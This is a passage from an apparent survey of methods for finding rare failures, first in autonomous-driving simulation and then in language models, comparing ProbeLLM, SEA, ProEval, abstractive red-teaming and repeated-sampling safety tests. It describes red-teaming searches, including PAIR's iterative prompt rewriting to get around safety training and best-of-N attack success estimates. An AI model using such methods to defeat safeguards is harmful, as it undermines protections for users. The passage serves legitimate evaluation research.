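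In normal simulated traffic, the car under test crashed 1.58 times per 10 million drives. In the trained traffic, it crashed 3.2 times per thousand drives, about 20,000 times as often. Feng and colleagues then weighted each crash by how likely the same events would be in normal traffic. With this method, estimating the normal crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives on average. Normal traffic required 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. This comparison doesn't include the work of training the traffic.

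Their brute-force check used 234 million drives in normal traffic. At the measured crash rate, those drives would produce only about 37 crashes, so the "true" rate is uncertain by more than a quarter. They also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, too many to run as a check.

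One variant of the method learned from traffic that became more dangerous during training, so it produced more and more crashes, but it underestimated the crash rate.

### Long sequences with no early warning

*Adaptive stress testing*, developed by Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford and others, looks for the most likely way a system could fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recounts an early application to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a car's sensors. The program receives a penalty of −log *P* for each disturbance, where *P* is the disturbance's probability, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The failure whose disturbances are jointly the most probable therefore gets the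 best score.

These rewards do little to help find a first failure. The penalty comes only at the end of the run, and the deduction at each step favours ordinary disturbances, which a good system can handle. Testers often add a near-miss score, such as the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) compares three search methods with and without that score, on a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. Each method ran for the same number of iterations.

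| Scenario | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: near-miss score, 50 steps | Found the likeliest failure | Found a failure | Found a failure, but did worst |
| Medium: no score, 50 steps | Found none | Found a likelier failure than Go-Explore | Found a failure |
| Hard: no score, 100 steps | Found none | Found none | Found a failure |

Go-Explore had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks before earning any reward. The method stores varied situations reached in earlier runs. For each new run, it picks a stored situation, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely visited, returns there by repeating the recorded disturbances, and then tries random ones. It can therefore build up a long sequence of disturbances in pieces, whereas a search that always starts from the beginning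 must get the whole sequence right in one attempt. Splitting, a method for estimating rare probabilities, also restarts runs from intermediate points.

Koren and Kochenderfer followed each successful search with a focused stage. They trained a neural network on the last steps of the failure, then from earlier and earlier starting points, to find more likely versions of the same crash. This stage found a more likely version of every failure, but each iteration used a batch ten times as large as in the first stage, so most of the testing went into refining crashes already found.

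The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the near-miss score, because the easy scenario also placed the pedestrian closer to the car's path, so that average behaviour led to a collision. Deep reinforcement learning may have failed on the medium and hard scenarios partly because crashes there required unlikely disturbances. Those two scenarios give a clearer comparison, since they differ only in the number and length of the time steps. Doubling the number of steps was enough to make tree search fail.

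### How much near-misses reveal

Naziri and Stocco (*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025) tested whether small changes to a near-miss can produce a crash. Their program, Foresee, examines drives that ended safely and finds moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian nearly crossed the car's path. It restarts the simulation a few seconds before each moment and runs four variants, changing the other vehicle's model or steering.

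Across two driving systems, Foresee caused 122 collisions in total on average, compared with 53 when the restarts came at random moments. Most of the difference came from InterFuser, where Foresee caused 94 collisions and random restarts caused 33. On Transfuser, the figures were 28 and 21. Naziri and Stocco also restarted InterFuser's drives at every second, which took about 43 days of computing and produced 233 collisions. Foresee's 94 collisions were 40% of that number. The exhaustive search probably counted some collisions more than once because its restarts overlapped, so Foresee may have found a larger share of the distinct ones.

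*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that existing autopilots can pass a dangerous test but fail a milder version of it, contrary to what engineers often assume. Local smoothness can therefore fail in driving. A tester who skips the milder cases would miss the autopilot failures that occur there.

Testers can also make a broad stage faster by running it in a simpler simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) gave each method three hours to test emergency braking. A simple simulator ran 663 tests, but a detailed one confirmed only 17 of its failures on average. Used alone, the detailed simulator ran 360 tests and found 76 failures. The two simulators' results mostly matched in safe scenarios and differed in dangerous ones, so the simple simulator was least reliable in the scenarios the tester was looking for.

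SimFusion uses the simple simulator only when a trained classifier predicts that it would give the same verdict as the detailed one, and it found 247 failures. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, but across their braking and lane-cutting tests it had only a 17% advantage over choosing the simulator at random. Most of the improvement over the detailed simulator alone therefore seems to come from using both simulators, rather than from how the classifier chooses between them. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) instead uses a few tests of the real target to correct quick predictions, and reports up to twice as many failures as random sampling.

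### Many copies of one crash

A search that finds more failures may find fewer kinds of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tended to return to the same failure, and that adding a reward for differences between runs produced more variety. Sorokin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced many detailed simulations with a model's predictions of the test results. In the braking scenario, this approach found 164 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone, but they covered only 11% of the clusters of similar failures, compared with 60% for the simulator alone.

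Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared random testing with five *fuzzers*, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs, often by altering earlier ones. Each method had 12 hours per task. On the two simpler tasks, random testing found more crashes than every fuzzer except MDPFuzz, which found more. On the simplest task, driving a small car up a hill, MDPFuzz led by only 5,861 crashes to 5,731, because its tests were about 1.4 times as likely to cause a crash as random ones but also took about 1.4 times as long.

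MDPFuzz did better in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, where it found 291 crashes and random testing found 157. But MDPFuzz's crashes fell into only two clusters of similar behaviour, while those from random testing fell into an average of 6.2. Another fuzzer found 188 crashes in 10.4 clusters. MDPFuzz's crashes came from a wider range of driving conditions than those of the other two methods, so varied inputs did not guarantee varied crashes. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that reward varied inputs, such as the extension of Indago in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025).

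Random testing is also a useful check on claims that guided search works better. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated a study in which a guided method had beaten random testing. The advantage disappeared once they corrected a problem with how the original study measured collisions. They then redesigned the learning program, and the new version beat random testing.

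### What carries over to text

Foresee's approach is the hardest to transfer to language models. It uses physical distances to recognise near-misses and small changes to a vehicle to explore around them, and text has no natural equivalent of either.

Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on pass/fail results alone. They argue that classical rare-event methods would have worked poorly there because those methods need a graded score. A developer could train a similar predictor on the failures of earlier versions of a language model, but the failures may change between versions, as they did in Xu and colleagues' tasks.

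Go-Explore's way of restarting also works for conversations. A tester can save a transcript and resume it from any turn, but if the agent uses tools, the tester must also restore its files and the rest of its environment. The tester must still decide which conversations are different enough to store.

Brute-force checks are feasible for narrow questions, such as how often one prompt fails in 10,000 samples. Checking everything that users might ask requires far more responses and a judge that rarely makes mistakes. Where no such check is possible, a tester can limit the harm from a bad guide by running both random and guided tests. Uesato and colleagues propose this for estimating failure rates. The tester uses the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. This method takes at most about twice as many tests as random sampling alone.

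## Experiments comparing search strategies on language models

A program that searches for failures in a language model has to write new questions and decide which answers are wrong. In most of the experiments below, another language model writes the questions, and a judge compares each answer from the target model with a reference answer. The programs differ mainly in how they use earlier results to choose the next question.

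### ProbeLLM: switching between broad and local tests

ProbeLLM begins with a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions with known answers. It puts these questions to the target model until it has collected a set number of wrong answers. Each wrong answer becomes a starting point in two trees of questions, one for the broad Macro mode and one for the local Micro mode. The program then repeats these steps:

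1. It chooses Macro or Micro, whichever has the higher branch score.
2. It works down that mode's tree, following the highest-scoring branch, until it reaches a question with room for another follow-up.
3. A question-writing model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiment, writes a new question to suit the mode. For Macro, its prompt includes a typical question from each topic so far, as examples of what to avoid.
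4. The question writer works out a reference answer, using web searches and Python code where they help.
5. The target model answers, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the answer matches the reference.
6. The program adds the result to the record of every question along the path, which changes the scores for the next round.

When the budget runs out, the program sorts the failures into groups. GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure, and the program turns the question and this description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program groups failures whose embeddings lie close together and sets isolated ones aside as noise. A language model then describes what the failures in each group have in common. To see where the failure stops, it compares failures at the edge of the group with the most similar questions that the target model got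 right. In one group, the target model had designed databases that stored an author's name in two places, although it was asked for designs that prevent inconsistent updates.

Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 models, running 100 rounds on each of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and truthfulness. The models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong. The failures ProbeLLM found were more varied than those from the benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 240 failures found by ProbeLLM formed 19 groups, while about 240 from the benchmarks formed four.

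They also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier programs, again on Llama-3.1-8B. AutoDetect looks for topics behind the target model's weak answers and writes harder questions about them. PAIR, designed to get around safety training, repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target model's answers. Depending on the benchmark, the model got 71–90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, 38–67% of AutoDetect's and 35–46% of PAIR's. ProbeLLM left 37% of failures ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

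ProbeLLM had one advantage in this comparison, because it started from questions the model had already got wrong, while the other two started from a sample of benchmark questions. The budgets also differed. AutoDetect and PAIR each had 200 trials, and a trial could include several questions, while ProbeLLM had 100 rounds per benchmark. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that PAIR has a different purpose and include it only as a point of reference. A more useful baseline would have been GPT-5.2 writing questions with the same tools but no guidance from earlier results. Without that baseline, the high error rates could be due to GPT-5.2's skill at writing questions as much as to the search.

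The experiment provides little evidence about how to divide a budget between broad and local tests. Macro's share of the rounds ranged from 27% to 82% in the main experiment, and Huang and colleagues found that the error rate did not steadily rise or fall as that share changed. They take this as support for using both modes and letting the program choose between them. But they never ran either mode alone, and the program set Macro's share in response to the results, so the analysis is only correlational.

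In the published figures, 11 of the 12 models tended to have lower error rates on benchmarks where a larger share of the tests were broad. Local tests may be better at finding failures, or the program may keep testing locally where it is already finding them. Differences between the benchmarks could also produce the pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require fixing the ratio of broad to local tests in advance, for example at all broad, all local, and half of each, and running every version on the same models.

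Local tests used between 5% and 41% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on four of the five benchmarks, but 18% more on the general-knowledge benchmark. On those four benchmarks, a tester who pays by the token could therefore find as many failures for the same money even if local tests had a slightly lower failure rate.

### SEA: following similarity to past errors

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence on focused testing in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, using a search that spends almost its whole budget near earlier errors. The search, called stochastic error ascent (SEA), looks through the English Wikipedia, which they divided into 28.8 million paragraphs, for facts that a model gets wrong.

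SEA starts with 40 random paragraphs from 13 subject categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. If the target model gets more than half of a paragraph's 25 questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a source for the next round. SEA finds the 50 paragraphs closest in meaning to each source and tests 40 drawn at random from all of these. It drops a source if the model's average error rate is below 50% on the paragraphs that source has led to, directly or through other sources. After 20 rounds, SEA has asked 20,000 questions about 800 paragraphs. It chose only the first 40 paragraphs, or 5%, without using earlier results.

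Song and colleagues tested how much the similarity search contributes to SEA by replacing it with a random choice of paragraphs in every round, on four target models. The overall error rate hardly changed over the 20 rounds with random paragraphs, while with SEA it rose steeply at first and then levelled off. A version of SEA that never dropped weak sources did better than random choice but fell behind the full method after a few rounds. The question writer and the number of paragraphs per round were the same, so the improvement must come from choosing paragraphs that resemble earlier errors. Similarity in meaning therefore helps to predict failure, at least for factual questions.

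SEA also did better than AutoBencher, a program that builds difficult tests from Wikipedia pages on a given subject. With the same number of questions, eight models averaged a 38% error rate on SEA's questions and 30% on AutoBencher's. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 (30% against 27%) to 16 for DeepSeek-V3 (42% against 26%). Song and colleagues also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents the tasks. That figure compares error-prone paragraphs with failed tasks, so it is weak evidence about which search is better.

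None of these results measures how many kinds of error SEA finds. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of initial paragraphs affects where the search goes. They use the results to map each model's weak subjects and report, for example, that GPT-4o's errors were mainly in culture and the arts. But a search for paragraphs similar to those the model already got wrong will produce clusters of errors even if the model is just as weak in subjects the search never reached. To check such a map, a tester would need to test some random paragraphs from every subject throughout the search.

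### ProEval: predicting failures from other models' results

SEA uses the target model's errors to guide its search, so it must first find some. Another model's errors could provide a starting point, because models often get the same questions wrong. On the questions that SEA collected while testing DeepSeek-V3, six other models got only 35–56% right, and DeepSeek-V3 got 49%.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses results from other models to predict where a new one will fail. The approach resembles that of Uesato and colleagues, who trained failure predictors on weaker versions of a driving agent. ProEval's predictor is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the result of an untested question from the results of tested ones, giving more weight to similar questions. Each estimate comes with an uncertainty, which grows as the question becomes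 less similar to the tested ones.

ProEval combines predicted risk and uncertainty in one rule. A question *x* qualifies for testing if

μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*) ≥ λ

where μ(*x*) is the predicted score, on a scale where 0 is a pass and 1 a failure, σ(*x*) is the uncertainty, λ is the score that counts as a failure, and β sets how much benefit of the doubt an uncertain question gets. Among the questions that qualify, the program picks the one with the largest σ(*x*).

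Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are three candidates. Question A has a predicted score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, B has 0.6 and 0.3, and C has 0.2 and 0.4. With β at 0, A and B qualify, and the program tests B because its result is less certain. With β at 1, C also qualifies, since 0.2 + 0.4 is above 0.5, and the program tests C, which the model is predicted to answer correctly. A larger β therefore makes the search broader.

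The program can use this rule to choose from an existing set of questions. It can also give the chosen questions to a language model as examples and ask for a harder one. In the topic-first version, a bandit rule picks a topic, and the language model has to transfer the examples' difficulty to that topic. This is meant to keep the model from repeatedly writing the same puzzle.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning and on school mathematics questions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions, and each method had 100 tests per run. The variety score combines how different the questions are in meaning with how evenly they cover topics.

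| Method | Reasoning: failure rate | Reasoning: variety | Mathematics: failure rate | Mathematics: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Existing questions, chosen by the rule | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions, random topics | 20.0% | 0.71 | 5.3% | 0.73 |
| New questions, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
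| New questions, chosen examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| New questions, chosen examples and topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

On existing questions, the rule had a lift of 2.8 for reasoning and 4.3 for mathematics. It found the first failure after 3 tests instead of about 9 for reasoning, and after 4 instead of about 12 for mathematics.

Most of the gain on new questions comes from good examples. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues replaced the chosen examples with random ones, the failure rate fell from 40.3% to 22.3% on reasoning and from 27.7% to 6.3% on mathematics. Random examples did slightly worse than no examples at all, so the earlier questions shown to the question writer have to be ones that the target model is likely to fail.

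The effect of choosing topics is less clear. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested ten pairings of target model and question writer, trying four other target models and five other question writers besides the pairing in the table. Compared with using examples alone, choosing topics first raised the failure rate on reasoning in eight of the ten pairings and lowered it on mathematics in nine. The pairing in the table is an exception on both subjects. There, adding topics lowered the failure rate on reasoning to below the rate with no guidance, and raised it slightly on mathematics.

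A second version of the predictor, which adjusts the embeddings to fit past results, had failure rates of 33.0% on reasoning and 20.7% on mathematics, both with and without topics.

These comparisons remove the examples, the topics or both, but never only the predicted risk or only the uncertainty. They show that the predictor helps, but not whether the search benefits from preferring uncertain questions. Comparing the search with a version that always tests the question with the highest predicted risk would show this, as would comparing it with one that ranks questions only by uncertainty.

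ProEval can also estimate the overall failure rate. To do this, it picks the question whose result would most reduce the uncertainty of that estimate, whether or not the target model is likely to fail on it. The choice doesn't depend on the answers so far, so a tester can plan a whole batch in advance.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the information the predictor uses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1% of the questions in each of nine benchmarks. When the predictor used other models' results on the same questions, its estimate was closer to the true rate than random sampling's on all nine. On the reasoning benchmark, for example, it was off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. When the predictor instead measured similarity with unadjusted text embeddings, it did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine. Similarity of wording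 was therefore not good enough to estimate how common failures are, although it was good enough to find them in the experiment above.

The other models also have to resemble the target. In one analysis, using past results from poorly matched models raised the estimate's error by up to 100 times. To avoid this, ProEval groups models with similar results and makes no estimate if the target's group is too small. A model with a new kind of weakness would be a difficult case, because the older models' results would not show that weakness.

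### Abstractive red-teaming: searching for categories

The searches described so far were for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. Rahn and colleagues instead look for responses that break a rule of conduct. Their method, *abstractive red-teaming*, searches over categories of ordinary queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

They built the search from three kinds of model. They first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the attributes of each of 1.4 million public user queries. They then trained one model to write realistic categories, another to write realistic queries that fit a given category, and a separate scoring model for each of 12 principles. To grade a category, the program writes 16 queries that fit it, gets the target model's response to each, and averages the scores.

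The differences between these scores are meaningful, although the scores have no natural zero. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the scoring model predicts that a judge would call it worse about 88% of the time. A 5-point difference corresponds to more than 99%.

Rahn and colleagues ran 15 separate searches in parallel using **Query-Category Iteration**, which writes new queries from a description of the worst ones so far. They ran several because each search settled quickly into a region that depended on its starting queries. In each round, a search sends 240 queries. It divides 200 of them equally among categories that use one, two, three, four or all five of the attributes in the current description, and takes the other 40 from random categories. It then writes the next description from the five worst cases it has found in any round. The random categories keep a sixth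 of each later round broad, and the separate starts add breadth.

**Category-Level RL** trains the category writer by reinforcement learning. The search starts broad, because the writer at first produces categories about as often as they occur in the public queries. It gradually narrows as training makes high-scoring categories more likely. Rahn and colleagues left the query writer unchanged to keep the queries realistic. They rewarded each category for its single worst response, because this led to categories with a higher average score than rewarding the average did.

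They compared both algorithms with random sampling of categories. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target model, enough for random sampling to try about 6,400 categories. These are some of the average scores of the best category found, over three runs:

| Target model and principle | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, conspiracy theories | 0.2 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
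| Llama-3.1-8B, illegal activity | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, religious discrimination | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, abuse | −1.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |

On Llama, both algorithms beat random sampling for all 12 principles, and Category-Level RL scored highest for 11 of them. Both also beat random sampling on three other models, which Rahn and colleagues tested on four principles. Query-Category Iteration reached high scores with fewer queries, so it is better suited to searches when queries are limited, while Category-Level RL usually reached a higher score by the end. Rahn and colleagues give examples of bad behaviour from seven models, but they compare the algorithms with random sampling on only four of them.

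The scores show that both algorithms find bad responses efficiently, but not that ordinary users would encounter them. The program has a filter that gives the lowest possible score to queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. Rahn and colleagues used it to find their most surprising examples, such as prison survival lists that recommend illegal weapons, but switched it off for the comparison to keep the evaluation simple. As a result, some of the winning categories openly ask for bad behaviour. For the principle against abusing the user, for example, both algorithms arrived at queries that tell GPT-4.1-Mini to be insulting.

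Average scores also don't measure how often a model fails. Rahn and colleagues counted how often a particular behaviour occurred for a few categories. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in about 29% of its responses to Russian queries for a set number of bad things about Paris from a tourist's point of view. They give no comparable rate for random categories, so the lift over random categories is unknown.

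### Baselines, budgets and base rates

| Program | Baseline | Equal budget? | Goal measured | Failure rate of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues | AutoDetect and PAIR | No | Share of wrong answers, groups of failures | 35–67% |
| SEA, Song and colleagues | Random paragraphs | Yes | Share of wrong answers | Nearly constant over 20 rounds |
| SEA, Song and colleagues | AutoBencher | Yes, in number of questions | Share of wrong answers | 26–33% |
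| ProEval, Huang, Zeng and colleagues | Random choice and unguided writing | Yes, apart from the other models' results | Failure rate, tests to first failure, variety | 3–30% |
| Abstractive red-teaming, Rahn and colleagues | Random categories | Yes | Average score of the best category | Not given as a rate |

Most of these experiments compare a guided search with an unguided one, and the guided search usually does better. This supports using earlier results to choose tests. None of the experiments varies only the share of broad testing, so they don't show how long the broad stage should be.

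The failures were also far from rare. The lowest rate for an unguided method was 2.6%, when Gemma 3 wrote mathematics questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At that rate, 114 random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, whereas a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tests would require 300,000 tests for the same chance.

This matters most for ProbeLLM and SEA, because both need failures to start from and could use up their budget before finding one. ProEval could still start from other models' failures if the target model shares them. Abstractive red-teaming is better suited to rare failures because its graded scores serve as near-miss scores. These experiments don't establish whether the scores stay informative at very low failure rates.

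Wrong reference answers become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Human checkers judged 93.6% of a sample of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct. For ProEval, Huang, Zeng and colleagues checked 80 questions and found that the question writer had answered eight wrongly. In five of the eight, the target model gave the same wrong answer, so the program would have missed a real failure. In another, the target model's answer was correct but did not match the reference.

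One false failure in 80 questions makes little difference when 30% of answers are wrong. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the same rate of false failures would produce about 125 for every real one. SEA's reference answers were more reliable, since GPT-4o was given the relevant paragraph when it wrote them, and checkers found no errors in 1,000. But by the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000. Anyone using these programs to find rare failures would have to check each reported failure again, by a method that doesn't repeat the original mistake.

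### Variety and success rate

ProEval's results for existing questions show the same trade-off as some of the driving experiments, where searches that found more failures found fewer kinds. Choosing questions by the rule raised the failure rate on reasoning from 17.3% to 48.0%, while the variety score fell from 0.59 to 0.54. Writing new questions from the chosen examples lowered the failure rate to 40.3% but raised the variety score to 0.71, which is probably a good exchange for a tester who wants many kinds of failure.

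Choosing topics added little variety beyond what the examples already supplied. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.74 on reasoning and stayed at 0.73 on mathematics. There was hardly any room for improvement, because the formula gives only half credit for differences in meaning, which limits the reported scores to 0.75. On mathematics, topics also usually lowered the failure rate, so a tester who used them would tend to find fewer failures with no measured gain in variety.

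The bandit rule for choosing topics may also have had too few tests to work with. As in the 1,000-region example, the upper-confidence bonus outweighs the failure rates. After 100 tests, the bonus is still about 0.96 for a topic tested ten times. In the experiment, the rule spread its tests across topics about as evenly as the unguided methods did.

A more basic problem is that ProEval's score measures the variety of the questions rather than of the errors. A model might make the same arithmetic mistake in questions about trains, recipes and rents. ProbeLLM comes closer to counting kinds of error, because it groups failures by a description of what went wrong, but its evaluation doesn't report the capped count that Huang and colleagues propose.

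The two abstractive red-teaming algorithms show a trade-off between a category's reliability and its breadth. For the principle against abuse, Category-Level RL produced a category with more than ten conditions, including Spanish profanity and a particular closing phrase, and the mildest sampled response scored 8.4. Query-Category Iteration, limited to five attributes, found a broader category whose responses ranged from sympathetic (−3.7) to abusive (8.7). Rahn and colleagues saw the same difference in other runs.

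Which category is more useful depends on how many real queries fit each one. Rahn and colleagues don't estimate this, so we can't tell from their scores which is more useful. A developer could find out by counting the past queries that fit each category.

Variety also affects how useful the failures are for repairing a model. Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to find questions that two models got wrong, then trained the models on a mixture of those questions and ones they got right. The models improved on error-prone questions as the training set grew to 150–200 examples. Beyond that they gained less, and they did slightly worse with the largest sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger sets contained too many similar failures.

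## Shallow testing of many prompts, then repeated testing of a few

The programs in the previous section generated new questions as they ran. Often a tester has a fixed list of prompts and has to decide how many responses to sample for each. One kind of staged search samples a few responses to every prompt, then many more to a small selection of them. The second stage is worthwhile only if some prompts are much more likely to cause failures than others.

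### Two sets of queries with the same failure rate

Imagine two sets of 10,000 queries, both with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In the even set, every query fails once in 10,000 samples. In the concentrated set, ten queries fail 10% of the time and the other 9,990 never fail.

Sampling every query five times produces about five failures on average in either set. Another 100 samples of a query that failed would then produce an average of ten failures in the concentrated set, but only 0.01 in the even set, the same as 100 samples of any other query there.

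| | Even set | Concentrated set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in five samples per query | 5 | 5 |
| Queries that fail at least once | 5 | 4.1 |
| Chance that some query fails more than once | 0.1% | 57% |
| Expected failures in 100 more samples of a query that failed | 0.01 | 10 |
| Lift from resampling that query | 1 | 1,000 |

Follow-up is therefore worthwhile when the distribution of risk has a heavy tail. Testers can often tell from the broad stage whether it does, because a prompt that fails twice in five samples is strong evidence that the risk is not spread evenly across prompts.

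Resampling the queries that failed won't find the other six risky queries in the concentrated set, because those passed all five samples, just as the harmless ones did. Sampling every clean query another 100 times would take about a million responses, so the tester needs a way to guess which clean queries to resample.

### Hidden failures on AIR-Bench

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested whether a program can make that guess. They ran two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and policies. Each model answered every prompt five times and then 150 times in an independent run. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

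| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate over all responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures: clean in the 5, failed in the 150 | 790 | 214 |

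Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and three-quarters of those on which Gemma could. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), an earlier paper by Keita Broadwater, describes the same pattern and also reports that models' safety rankings change as the number of samples grows.

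Both models resemble the concentrated set more than the even one. With 150 responses per prompt, Qwen failed at least once on only 27% of the prompts. If it had failed 7.5% of the time on every prompt, five responses each would have exposed about 1,840 prompts, and 150 would have exposed practically all of them. Prompts that led to a failure in the short run also tended to lead to one in the long run. This happened with 764 of Qwen's 771 such prompts and 76 of Gemma's 84.

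To find the hidden failures, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-response results to predict how likely a prompt is to fail from an embedding of its text and 35 simple measurements, such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a version of the program trained without the results for that prompt or any other with the same intent. They then ranked the prompts with no failures so far and looked up how the top tenth had done in the 150-response run.

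For Qwen, the top tenth was 493 prompts, of which 201 had failed. These were 25.4% of the hidden failures, a lift of 2.54 over the 10% expected in a random tenth (95% confidence interval 2.30–2.81). For Gemma, the top tenth was 561 prompts with 40 failures, or 18.7% of the hidden failures, a lift of 1.87 (95% confidence interval 1.34–2.36). Picking the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. Picking the longest prompts also worked almost as well for Gemma, with a lift of 1.64, but was worse than choosing at random for Qwen.

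### Costs and missed failures

Three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth. Other failures probably didn't appear in the 150 responses, because a prompt that fails once in 1,000 samples has only a 14% chance of failing at least once in 150.

The follow-up also took many more responses per failing prompt than the broad stage. In the broad stage, Qwen gave 28,470 responses and 771 prompts failed, which is 37 responses per failing prompt. Giving 150 responses to each of the top 493 prompts takes 73,950 more, or 368 for each of the 201 new finds. Stopping at each prompt's first failure would cut this by less than half, because the 292 prompts that never failed would still take 150 responses each, or 218 per find. For Gemma, the number of responses per failing prompt rises from 339 in the broad stage to about 2,100 in the follow-up. Someone who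 can easily get more prompts of the same kind, and only wants to find as many failing ones as possible, should therefore test new prompts before resampling old ones. Follow-up makes more sense when the list of prompts is complete, or when users send those particular prompts often.

Errors by the judge are a more serious problem. One author scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 80.0%. Repeated sampling gives the judge many chances to make a mistake on the same prompt. If it wrongly marks one safe response in 3,900 as a failure, 150 responses to each of Gemma's 5,610 clean prompts would produce about 214 false hidden failures, as many as the study found. A check of 200 responses cannot rule out an error rate that low. The lift shows that the reported failures were not spread at random over the prompts, but the program could have learned to predict the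 judge's mistakes if the judge makes more of them on some kinds of prompt.

Broadwater and Broadwater repeated the experiment with Qwen on StrongREJECT, the set of 313 openly harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used, this time taking five responses per request and then 20 more. With a system prompt telling the model to be careful, the top tenth contained one of only two hidden failures, a lift of 4.98 based on a single prompt. Without the system prompt, the top tenth contained 3 of 21 hidden failures, when a random choice would have found about two. Broadwater and Broadwater treat these results only as supporting evidence because the numbers are too small to show much.

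They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to a low 0.2. Angell and colleagues used 1.0, so the two studies' counts of failing prompts are not directly comparable.

A tester can also estimate how many prompts would fail with even more samples. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by fitting a curve to the spread of failure probabilities across harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the percentage of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar fit and adds a rule for dividing samples unevenly among problems.

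### Forecasting the riskiest query

All of this concerns prompts the tester already has. Jones and colleagues instead forecast the failure probability of the riskiest query among the many that users have yet to send. Queries differ in their probability of failure even when no test fails. One may fail once in a million samples and another once in a billion. The differences among the riskiest few indicate how much higher the top probability is likely to be in a larger set.

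The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes the tail that leads to each. The Fréchet type arises when the chance of an extreme value falls slowly, as a power law, the Gumbel type when it falls exponentially, and the Weibull type when the values have a hard upper limit.

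Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, after a change of scale. Their method has five steps:

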